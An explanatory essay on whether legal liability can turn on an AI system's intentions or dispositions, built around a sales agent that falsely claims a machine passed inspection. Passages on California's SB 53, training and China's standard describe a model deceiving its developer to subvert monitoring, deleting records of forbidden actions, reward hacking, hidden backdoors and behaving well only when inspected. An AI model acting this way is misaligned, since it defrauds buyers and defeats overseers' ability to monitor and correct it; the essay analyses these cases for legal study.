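# Legal liability that depends on an AI system's values, intentions or dispositions, and whether these can be verified

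## What it means for liability to depend on an AI system's inner states

Many legal rules make the outcome of a case depend on what someone wanted, knew or was inclined to do. Fraud differs from honest error in this respect, as murder often does from manslaughter. Companies now use AI systems to sell, negotiate and advise with little supervision, so lawyers and AI researchers have begun to ask whether such rules can apply to software and what evidence could satisfy them. They are looking for evidence of inner states, which are features of an AI system that are not directly visible in its outputs, such as goals, values, intentions, knowledge or dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions have occurred.

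Suppose a used-machinery dealer puts an AI sales agent on its website. The agent runs on a language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Another firm, the developer, trained the model, and the dealer is the deployer because it put the model to use. A buyer asks about a machine, and the agent replies that it passed an inspection that never took place. The buyer pays, the machine breaks down, and the repair costs more than the buyer saved on the purchase.

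The agent may have written that sentence by mistake, because it found an inspection report for a similar machine in the dealer's files and matched it to the wrong serial number. It may have been indifferent to the truth and, with no record either way, written what sellers usually say at that point in a conversation. Or it may have intended to deceive the buyer. In that case, it looked up the record, found no inspection, and claimed there had been one because buyers who hear of an inspection tend to buy. The buyer reads the same words and loses the same amount of money in all three cases.

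If a human salesperson had written those words, the explanation could change the legal result. In *Whipp v. Iverson* (1969), the buyers of a motor business alleged that the seller had told them it came with an Oldsmobile franchise. General Motors refused to transfer the franchise. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument that the claim had to fail because the buyers had not alleged an intentional falsehood. It explained that a claim for misrepresentation can rest on intent, negligence or strict responsibility. All three require a false statement of fact that the buyer believed and relied on to his loss. A claim based on intent, known as deceit, also requires that the speaker knew the statement was false, or didn't care whether it was true, and meant the buyer to act on it. Negligence requires only a lack of ordinary care. Under strict responsibility, a speaker can be liable despite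 acting in good faith if he had a financial interest in the deal and spoke either from personal knowledge or in circumstances where he ought to have known the truth.

The deceiving salesperson therefore commits deceit, and the indifferent one probably does too, since the court approved the view that a person intends to deceive if he asserts a fact while aware that he does not know whether it is true. The mistaken salesperson does not, though the buyer may still win on one of the other grounds, or cancel the sale, which the court allowed even for innocent misstatements. The grounds differ in how the court measures damages, how strong the proof must be and how far the buyer was entitled to rely on the statement. Buyers who cannot tell what a seller knew or intended tend to plead every ground. In a later Wisconsin Supreme Court case (2004) about building debris buried on a plot of land, the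 plaintiff alleged intentional, negligent and strict-liability misrepresentation on a single set of facts.

### The ladder of mental states

The mental-state element of a legal wrong is the part that requires a certain state of mind; in criminal law it is usually called mens rea. The best-known attempt to classify these states is the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a template for legislatures. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, the Code was meant to replace older words with no fixed meaning, such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", with four defined terms. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counted twenty-five US states whose culpability provisions show the Code's influence.

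| Mental state | What the Code requires | A human salesperson who fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The conduct or result is the actor's conscious object | Wants the buyer to believe in an inspection that never happened |
| Knowledge | The actor is aware of the fact, or practically certain of the result | Knows that nobody inspected the machine, and recites the usual script anyway |
| Recklessness | The actor consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Suspects that nobody inspected it, and says "passed" without looking |
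| Negligence | The actor should be aware of such a risk and is not | Never thinks of opening a file that any careful seller would open |

Proof of a more culpable mental state also satisfies a requirement for any less culpable one. If a statute doesn't specify a mental state, the prosecutor must show at least recklessness, so negligence is enough for conviction only if the legislature has provided for it. The Code also treats a person as knowing that a fact exists if he is aware of a high probability that it does, unless he actually believes it does not.

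The ladder applies to each element of an offence separately, which matters for the sales agent. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, discusses the Code's offence of making a false or misleading written statement for the purpose of obtaining property. The offender must have that purpose, but need only know that the statement is false or misleading, or be reckless about whether it is. Anyone selling a machine has the purpose of getting paid for it, so that element is easy to establish. A trial would depend on whether the agent's attitude to the missing inspection was one of mistake, indifference or deception.

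Civil law defines intent more broadly. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, a person intends a consequence if he acts with the purpose of producing it, or acts "knowing that the consequence is substantially certain to result" (as reprinted by CALI, a publisher of free legal casebooks). The Code would call the latter knowledge and rank it below purpose. This Restatement volume deals with physical and emotional harm, so it does not govern a buyer's purely financial loss, but its definition shows how much the wording of a legal test can matter. Under it, a plaintiff can prove intent by showing that the actor foresaw the consequence as nearly certain, without showing that the actor wanted anything. For an AI system, a prediction somewhere in its processing would therefore be enough, while proof of purpose would require something like a goal.

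Negligence, the lowest level of fault, differs from the others because it describes something missing from the actor's mind rather than something present in it. It is an objective standard, meaning a legal test that compares conduct with what a reasonable actor would have done, regardless of what this actor wanted. Contract law relies heavily on such tests. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), cite *Lucy v. Zehmer*, in which a man who had signed away his farm said that he had been joking. The Virginia court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Objective standards can still depend partly on the actor's mind. As O'Keefe and colleagues note, courts that apply a reasonableness test often look at what the defendant knew, and the Code itself measures negligence against the circumstances known to the actor.

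Strict liability goes further by imposing liability for harm without proof of fault or state of mind. The Code confines it largely to minor offences, but it is common in commerce. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-313*, that state's version of a uniform sales rule, a seller's affirmation of fact about the goods creates a warranty once it becomes part of the basis of the bargain, even if the seller did not specifically intend to give one. "It passed inspection" is an affirmation of fact, so if the agent's words count as the dealer's, the dealer has promised an inspected machine. The agent's reason for writing the sentence does not matter to this warranty claim, but it does matter if the buyer alleges deceit or a prosecutor brings charges.

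### Who answers for the agent

If an AI agent replaces the human salesperson, the agent itself cannot be the defendant, because current law holds people and companies liable, not AI systems. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, explains that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. Gervais and Nay take the same position for the United States. The *Model Penal Code* also has little room for software, since its "persons" are human beings and, where relevant, corporations and associations, and it defines an act as a bodily movement. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that state representative Adrielle Camuel is proposing a law to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it as a shield from criminal liability.

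When liability in English law depends on a state of mind, the state of mind that counts is that of a human being or company behind the AI system. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of judges and lawyers, published a legal statement in July 2026, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports its view that a chatbot's false statement can amount to deceit only if the developer or user intended the false output, or was reckless about its truth, and also intended someone to believe it. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that an employer's vicarious liability, meaning liability for a wrong that someone else commits, needs a legal person who committed the wrong, so a buyer cannot treat an AI agent as an employee for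 this purpose. No English court has decided whether an AI system can make a statement on a company's behalf, but a company that presents a chatbot as speaking for it runs a clear risk of liability.

The Law Commission discusses a case much like the machinery dealer's. A company lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements about the company's products persuade more people, and it sends them with no human check. English law makes it a crime to make such statements knowingly or recklessly to induce an investment. But the employees never saw the messages, so it is hard to say that the company knew they were false. To have been reckless, the company must have been aware of a risk of false statements and taken it unreasonably, which is also hard to show if the behaviour was unforeseen or seemed very unlikely. There may therefore be no crime. The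 Commission adds that this need not be a defect in the law, since many harms happen without anyone being to blame.

This has an odd result in the case of the used machine. If the dealer's staff knew nothing and had no reason for suspicion, their legal position is the same whether the agent set out to deceive or misread a serial number.

### Three ways an inner state can matter

The agent's inner state can still matter if a court imputes it to a person or company to establish an element of a wrong. Imputation means assigning one actor's act or state of mind to another, as when an employee's knowledge counts as the company's. If a court imputed the agent's aim to the dealer, the dealer could be liable for deceit even though no human there had lied. This assumes that the agent has an aim the law can recognise, which scholars dispute. A more conventional basis for liability would be the dealer's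 own recklessness. If the dealer had read complaints about invented inspections and left the agent running, it would have ignored a known risk, namely the agent's disposition to invent them. The buyer's lawyer would have to show that the agent had this disposition and that the dealer was aware of it.

An inner state can also count as a product defect. The buyer would claim that the model tends to invent reassuring facts whenever a sale is at risk, and that a product with this tendency is badly designed. The court would not need to decide what the agent meant by a particular sentence. Gervais and Nay describe US courts as moving in this direction. Courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, outside strict product liability, but in recent chatbot cases they have begun to examine it as a designed product. Gervais and Nay expect plaintiffs to argue that developers designed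 systems defectively so as to manipulate users. English law gives the buyer less protection. According to Enyo Law, strict product liability there applies to AI only inside physical products such as robots, and it covers death, injury and damage to private property, but not a bad bargain on a machine.

Finally, a legislature or a purchaser can require a system to have a certain inner state before anything has gone wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that, in high-stakes settings such as government, the law should require AI agents to have "a strong motivation to obey the law" as one of their basic drives. A city buying an agent to handle its contracts could include the same requirement in its tender. Most requirements set in advance don't refer to inner states. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) describes a law that lists a dozen "unsafe AI companion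 features" and bans them when a companion chatbot interacts with a child. The state's attorney general can sue the developer, and the penalties include damages, closure of the chatbot and destruction of data. An official can check for many of these features by reading transcripts, but transcripts can't establish whether a system has a strong motivation to obey the law, because a system that obeys only while it expects an inspection could produce the same transcripts.

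### How a language model gets its behaviour

A court could have found the answer in the code of an older kind of program. The Law Commission contrasts today's models with rule-based systems, in which people wrote the rules. A rule-based sales program might contain a line that made it mention an inspection only if the file held a certificate. An expert witness could read that line to the judge or report that it was missing.

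A language model's behaviour comes from training instead of being written down in this way. The developer starts with a set of adjustable numbers, often billions of them, and a collection of text. The Law Commission estimates that a person reading day and night would need thousands of years to finish the collection. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and after each attempt a procedure shifts the numbers slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. A model that predicts such text well has learned grammar, a great many facts, and how salespeople talk, including dishonest ones.

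Further training narrows this range. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the first model toward answers the second model scores highly. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced, the developer writes principles in ordinary language, and a model uses them to criticise, revise and rank answers, which then serve as training material. O'Keefe and colleagues think developers who use these methods are arguably trying to instil dispositions. The deployer may then fine-tune the model by training it further on the deployer's own examples, and usually adds written instructions about the job.

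A trained AI model is a file of numbers and a short program that multiplies and adds them. The same program would run an honest model or a dishonest one. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that the difficulty is connecting the numbers to concepts that people care about. Secrecy is a lesser obstacle, since the developer's engineers can look at every number. Gervais and Nay quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

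A court can read the written principles and the dealer's instructions. They are good evidence of what the two companies wanted, but weaker evidence of what the model learned, because training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well. The Law Commission uses the researchers' term "reward hacking" for systems that achieve a target by means their developers did not intend. Suppose the dealer fine-tuned its agent on conversations that ended in a sale, and buyers in those conversations had often been told about an inspection. Training would make the agent more likely to mention an inspection, whether or not one had taken place. The dealer's instructions might always have included "be honest", and a judge who ordered both companies to hand over all their source code would find no instruction to lie. That absence would not show whether the agent had lied or had merely misread a serial number.

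## Laws and court rulings that look to an AI system's aims or values

Several laws use words such as "deceptive", "objective" and "neutral" about AI systems, and courts have had to decide whose knowledge counts when software makes a contract or a false statement. Most of these rules depend on what a person knew or on what the system wrote. A few refer to something in the system itself but give regulators and judges little help in finding it.

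### Manipulation under the EU AI Act

One of the practices banned by the European Union's AI Act is close to the machinery dealer's case. Article 5(1)(a), as Inside Privacy quotes it, covers an AI system that deploys subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" "with the objective, or the effect of materially ..." people's behaviour. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, adds that somebody must have marketed the system, put it into service or used it, and that harm must follow or be reasonably likely. The Act requires that harm to be significant. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the distortion must also appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The ban has applied since February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover,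 whichever is higher.

The article does not specify whose objective counts. Its wording suggests the AI system's, since the system is what "deploys" the techniques. Under the Act's preamble, the provider or deployer need not have intended significant harm. The European Commission goes further in its guidelines, which do not bind courts. Under these, the ban can cover a system that nobody designed to manipulate, such as one that picked up manipulative techniques from its training data or learned during training on human feedback that manipulation scores well. Under the same guidelines, a chatbot's false statements need not count as deceptive techniques if its provider did not intend them, particularly if the provider has warned users and built in suitable safeguards.

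The words "or the effect" mean that a regulator usually doesn't have to prove the objective. If the dealer's agent invents inspections and buyers pay for machines they would otherwise have refused, the regulator can rely on that effect. A buyer would have more trouble showing that one bad purchase is significant harm. But the leniency toward fabrication makes the agent's inner state relevant again. An agent that misread a serial number probably falls outside the ban, while one that learned to lie because lying sells falls within it, even though both can produce identical sentences. I expect regulators to settle such cases by looking at the warnings and safeguards, because they can examine those directly.

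### A model that deceives its developer

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to describing an AI system's own conduct. It requires companies that train the largest "frontier" models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists four kinds of incident. Three involve actual harm, such as injury or death resulting from the theft of a model's weights (the adjustable numbers that make it up). The fourth requires no injury. In the wording that the California State Assembly analysed, it covers a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer "to subvert" the developer's controls or monitoring, except in an evaluation meant to provoke such behaviour. The enacted text adds that the conduct must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

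Deceiving someone usually means knowing the truth and hiding it, and "to subvert" suggests an aim, but the Act defines neither phrase. Suppose a developer's logs show that a model deleted the record of a forbidden action. The model may have been clearing temporary files, as it does at the end of most tasks, or it may have been trying to hide what it had done. The developer has to judge first which it was, because it holds the logs. It must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

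The penalty is for breaking the reporting rules, so a court would ask what the developer had discovered as well as what the model had done. This gives developers an incentive to examine their models less closely, since they would then discover less. The rule does not cover the dealer's sales agent, because the agent misled a buyer and this part of the Act concerns models that mislead their developers.

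The Act raises the question of intent more sharply in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition includes a model that acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that, "if the conduct had been committed by a human", would be murder, assault, extortion or theft, including theft by false pretense. Lying about an inspection to get a buyer's money is a standard example of false pretense. But in California a human commits that crime only by intending to deceive, so anyone applying the clause has to decide whether the hypothetical human had that intent. Using the agent's own state of mind assumes that it has one, while presuming an intent to deceive would turn every costly error into a theft. The machinery buyer's case won't require a court to choose, because the definition requires a risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single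 incident.

### Socialist values by question bank

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers and users of public AI services to uphold the twelve core socialist values, which include patriotism, harmony, integrity and friendliness. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) sets quantitative tests for this duty. This recommended national standard took effect in November 2025 and supports the filing and registration of AI services that can shape public opinion.

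An appendix lists 31 types of risk. Eight of them count as violations of the core values, including incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, promotion of ethnic hatred, and false and harmful information. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Each of the 17 risks that concern core values or discrimination needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others at least 20. The model passes only if at least 90% of its sampled answers contain none of the 31 risks.

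A model that declined every question would do well on that measure, so the provider also needs a bank of at least 500 questions the model must refuse and another of at least 500 it must not refuse. The second bank covers subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The drafters built the standard on technical guidance from February 2024, which was that a model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer.

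The test checks for the absence of eight kinds of content rather than measuring the twelve positive values, which include integrity and friendliness. If an answer included the invented inspection, a tester could mark it as false information or, under another heading, as a violation of business ethics, without knowing why the agent wrote it. The pass rate is also an average. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a model could fail all 50 questions on each of three core-value risks (7.5% of the total) and still pass if it answered nearly everything else acceptably and the sampled questions were representative of the bank.

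Two of the standard's requirements apply to the model itself, not just the finished service. The 90% requirement applies to the model's original output, before any further processing, so a provider cannot meet it by adding a filter that blocks forbidden words. Providers must also regularly inspect their models for backdoors, which are concealed behaviours triggered by a particular input. A backdoor is a hidden disposition in the strict sense, because the model may have it for years without anyone supplying the trigger.

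Passing the question test is weaker evidence of what a model is disposed to do. The standard suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to optimise the model and then test it again, which trains the model to answer questions of that sort. Euronews (2024) described a Chinese company whose model failed its first round of official testing for unclear reasons, then passed after the company had been "guessing and adjusting". The company had found answers the officials would accept without having to find out what else in the model had changed.

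### Neutrality in models the US government buys

The United States also has a values requirement for the language models that federal agencies buy. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, sets out two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers toward any ideological dogma. Developers must also not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily see them.

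The neutrality principle therefore sets one requirement for the model and another for the people who made it, and one can be met without the other. A model may lean toward one party because its training text did, without anyone at the developer noticing. That model is not neutral, even though nobody intentionally encoded the bias. A developer may also try to slant a model and fail, so that the model is neutral despite the developer's intention.

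In the implementing guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), White House budget director Russell Vought tells agencies how to judge compliance and gives them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. An agency must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, system or data, resources for users, and a way for users to report biased outputs. If it wants more assurance, it can ask about training, developers' standing instructions to the model, and bias tests, such as those using matching pairs of politically oriented prompts. Where practicable, it should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

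An official using this list would judge a model by its documentation and its test answers. The standing instructions might reveal an intention to slant the model, if the developer had written it there. Vought also tells agencies to make the relevant requirements material to payment, so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. That wording could also matter under the False Claims Act, which penalises contractors who knowingly make false statements that are material to a government payment. A vendor that certified a model as neutral might be liable, but only if the vendor itself knew otherwise.

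The guidance exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Agencies are still carrying it out. In May 2026, for example, the Department of Energy (2026) passed on the two principles in a letter about its own purchasing.

### Whose knowledge counts when software acts

Judges have faced a narrower problem, because contract and defamation claims already have an established mental-state element and judges must decide whom it applies to. The leading contract case is *Quoine v B2C2*, decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017 a fault cut the exchange off from outside price data. B2C2's program then used a price its programmer had set for when data was insufficient, ten bitcoin for one ether, which was about 250 times the market rate. The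 exchange's software was closing the positions of customers who appeared to be short of collateral, and it bought ether for them at that price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were void because its customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it. No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority asked what the programmer had known or believed from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were formed. In particular, they asked whether he had set the fallback price expecting that only a mistaken party would accept it, and intending to profit from the mistake. They found that he had not, and B2C2 won its contract claim. Jonathan Mance dissented and would have applied an objective standard, asking whether an honest and reasonable trader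 who knew the circumstances would have recognised at once that something had gone wrong.

The majority's approach worked because the program was deterministic. It did what the programmer had written, and he could explain in court why he had written "ten". If a judge applied the same approach to the machinery dealer's agent, there would be no comparable line of code to ask about. The engineers who trained the model would never have heard of the machine, so the judge would almost always find that their knowledge was innocent. The trial judge in *Quoine* foresaw some of this and said the law would need to develop for AI that could be said to have a mind of its own.

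In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case from May 2025, the radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation over ChatGPT's answers to a journalist who had asked it about a lawsuit. ChatGPT summarised passages accurately when the journalist pasted them in, but when he gave it only a link, it eventually invented a complaint accusing Walters of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, holding that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and his own doubts, and that Walters had suffered no damage.

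The judge also found that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault. As a public figure, he had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, and he had no evidence of either. He had not proved negligence either, because he could not identify a standard of care that OpenAI had failed to meet. Walters had argued that a careful company would not release a system that invents accusations. The judge answered that this would make OpenAI liable simply for operating ChatGPT, which would amount to strict liability. Her ruling depended on the company's knowledge and care, not on whether ChatGPT had in some sense "known" that it was inventing the complaint.

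### Florida's search for a guilty mind

In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over ChatGPT's conversations with Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of killing two people at Florida State University. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Uthmeier said in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). The legal theory is that anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as responsible as the person who commits it. But Florida's standard jury instruction on helpers requires that the helper consciously intended the crime to be committed. Since ChatGPT is not a person, prosecutors need to find that intent in a human being or a company.

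Their subpoenas fit that aim. They cover OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on users' threats and on cooperation with the police, along with organisation charts and staff lists. None of the listed items concerns the model's weights or test results.

In September 2026 Uthmeier proposed a law that would make companies criminally liable when their AI systems take part in crimes. It would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes such a system, including those with "practical control" over its design, training, deployment or safety settings, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. Penalties could include fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business in the state. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that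 his office has not specified what knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) quotes him at the press conference as asking about executives, "What intentionality was there? How aware were they". Legislators will not consider a bill before March 2027 unless there is a special session.

The state's civil case is further along. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, alleging that the company "knowingly released" ChatGPT while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). Florida asked for a temporary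 injunction on 28 September, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists that request as still under deliberation.

### Rulings that needed nobody's state of mind

A Munich court found liability more directly in LG München I (2026). On 28 May, it ordered Google to stop its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, from associating a publishing house and its subsidiary with subscription scams. The publishers said the system had mixed in information about unrelated companies. An AI sales agent would make the same sort of error if it matched an inspection report to the wrong serial number.

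Google replied that it was only displaying other people's information and could be liable only after being notified of an obvious violation. The court disagreed and treated the overviews as Google's own content. According to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026), the court reasoned that an overview reworks its sources into a new account and contains claims found in none of them, and that Google introduced the system and controls its algorithms. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the court also thought Google could check an overview against its sources without contacting their authors.

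The judges did not need to ask why the system wrote what it did, or whether anyone at Google knew, because German law does not require fault for an injunction of this kind. A claim for damages would require at least negligence. Each breach of the order can bring a penalty of up to €250,000, or detention for members of the company's management.

Vetrugno concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for the system's output. This is a broad conclusion to draw from an interim injunction by a regional court in Munich, and Google has said it will appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). But courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have accepted similar liability under different branches of German law, at least in principle, and the Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of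 Justice.

The court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) treated a chatbot as a product, and so avoided the question of its state of mind. Megan Garcia sued after her fourteen-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to the chatbot, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her negligence and defective design claims to proceed, but dismissed her claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. The companies had argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech, but the judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that they were speech at all. She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when an AI system does the choosing. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

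### A developer's influence as a security risk

In September 2026, a US federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had made the designation after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

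The government did not have to show that Claude had any particular value or hidden aim. Proving that a developer can influence its model is also far easier than proving the result of that influence, since every developer has this ability. But if the ability alone were enough, every AI supplier would be a risk. Officials presumably distinguished Anthropic from other suppliers by what they thought it might do with that ability, which is a judgment about the company's disposition.

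### Where each rule places the decisive fact

Some of these laws belong in more than one group because a single article can refer to a system's objective but allow proof of an effect instead.

| What decides the outcome | Rule or ruling | How someone would check it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system's own state | SB 53, deception of the developer | The developer interprets its own logs |
| | Chinese standard, backdoors | The provider inspects the model |
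| | EU AI Act, if "objective" means the system's | No settled method |
| A person's or company's state | *Quoine v B2C2* | Evidence of what the programmer knew and believed |
| | *Walters v. OpenAI* | Evidence of the company's knowledge and care |
| | Florida's criminal investigation | Company policies, staff lists, executives' awareness |
| | US order, "intentionally encode" | Vendor documents and standing instructions |
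| | Anthropic's designation | The developer's influence over its models, and officials' view of the risk |
| A named value, measured by outputs | Chinese standard, core socialist values | At least 90% of sampled answers free of listed risks |
| | US order, truth-seeking and neutrality | Test scores, documents and user reports |
| An effect, statement or design | EU AI Act, "effect" | Changes in people's behaviour, and harm |
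| | Munich ruling on AI Overviews | Whether the published statement was unlawful |
| | *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | The product's design and the company's care |

The rules that depend on the system's own state require only a report to a state office or an inspection by the provider. Where heavy fines, damages or criminal charges are possible, the authorities can rely on a human's state of mind, or on an effect that is sufficient without proof of the system's objective.

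In the example of the used machine, whether the agent was mistaken or deceiving matters most under the Commission's guidelines on the EU ban, which are more lenient toward unintended fabrication. Even there, the outcome may depend on the dealer's warnings and safeguards.

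## Whether the law should ascribe intentions to AI systems

A buyer who alleges deceit has to show that somebody meant to deceive. Nobody on the machinery dealer's staff did, and the engineers who trained the model had never heard of the machine, so the only remaining candidate is the AI sales agent. A court could ascribe the intention to the agent, which means treating it as having intended the deception for the purposes of the claim, whatever is true of its inner workings. Most of the scholars who write about ascription want a person or a company to pay in the end. They disagree about whether courts should ascribe intentions to AI systems as a step toward holding that person or company liable, and about what courts would gain by doing so.

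### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the view that today's AI programs don't have intentions in the way humans do. Liability often depends on intention, so a company that replaces its salespeople with software might escape liability for conduct that would be fraud if an employee did it. Ayres and Balkin think that replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not reduce anyone's duty of care.

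Ayres and Balkin would prevent this in two ways. Where necessary, the law should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. It should also hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to objective standards. Where a rule for humans requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the court would instead ask whether these people behaved reasonably. Where the rule for humans is already stricter than reasonableness, as it is for financial advisers who owe their clients the highest care, it would also apply to a company that gives the job to software. The essay's title does not reflect the presumption of intent. Ayres and Balkin deny that programs have intentions but are still willing to ascribe intentions to them.

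In the used-machine case, the presumption would settle only part of a deceit claim. Any seller can foresee that a buyer who is told of an inspection will believe it took place, so the agent would count as intending that belief whether it lied or misread a serial number. The presumption does not obviously cover knowledge that the statement was false, so the buyer would turn to the dealer's own conduct on that point and ask whether a reasonable dealer would have let the agent mention inspections without checking the file.

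Mental-state requirements protect people who cause harm innocently, and this proposal removes some of that protection. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law requires proof of a guilty mind mainly to preserve human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to show that the defendant understood he was putting others in fear, because speakers who are unsure where the line falls may censor themselves. These reasons do not apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself for fear of a lawsuit.

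That is true of the program, but the defendant would be a company, and companies do respond to such fears. A developer might make its model refuse to discuss any living person. Ayres and Balkin consider the readers who would lose information this way, and answer that the law does not usually protect listeners more than speakers. A newspaper that knowingly prints a lie about a politician is liable even if people want to read it. But the over-cautious developer has not knowingly published a lie, so this answer doesn't fully address the worry. The proposal is easier to accept for sales than for political speech, because society loses very little if a dealer's agent has to check the file before it mentions an inspection.

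Ayres and Balkin's proposal also suggests a standard of care under which developers should choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test thoroughly, keep updating their systems and warn users. The proposal predates the ruling in *Walters v. OpenAI*, where the radio host could not identify a standard of care that OpenAI had failed to meet. Ayres and Balkin added that a warning does not excuse a careless design, whereas the judge in *Walters* gave ChatGPT's warnings considerable weight.

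### Intentions as courts already find them

O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that AI systems lack intentions in the sense the law needs. They argue that many legal mental states are functional, meaning that they are defined by what they do rather than how they feel. On this view, an intention is largely a plan or disposition to act in ways that further some end and to avoid acting in ways that frustrate it. Someone can accept that an AI sales agent has such plans while doubting that it has any experiences.

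They think the law should not wait for philosophers to agree, but should ask which way of inferring or imputing mental states best protects society. They admit that the answer might be to ascribe none, but expect lawyers to find something better. Judges and juries cannot see into human minds either, so they infer intent from circumstances. For an AI system, the circumstances could include its instructions, how its developer trained it, what conduct its deployer tolerated, its written reasoning and its internal computations. They point out that if an agent repeatedly tries to persuade a vulnerable person to send money to its principal, it is hard even to describe what happened without saying that the agent intended to get the money.

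The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of describing things the intentional stance. Someone who adopts it predicts what a system will do from its goals and beliefs, without tracing the mechanism. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a legal version by Samir Chopra and Laurence White, under which a system has intentions if such descriptions work regularly and are the most useful way to explain and predict its behaviour. This test doesn't require examining the model's internals, but it does require evidence from more than one conversation. A single conversation can fit both "it wants the sale and thinks buyers like inspections" and "it misread the serial number", but only the first explanation predicts that the agent will invent more inspections when buyers hesitate.

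The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer's states have only derived intentionality, because any meaning in them comes from the people who designed the computer. Gervais and Nay answer that the law has never required intent to be original rather than derived. A company's intent also derives from people, as does the intent behind a contract that software concludes. This seems right for liability. Searle's argument is about what makes a state meaningful, and a buyer can seek compensation for lost money without settling that question.

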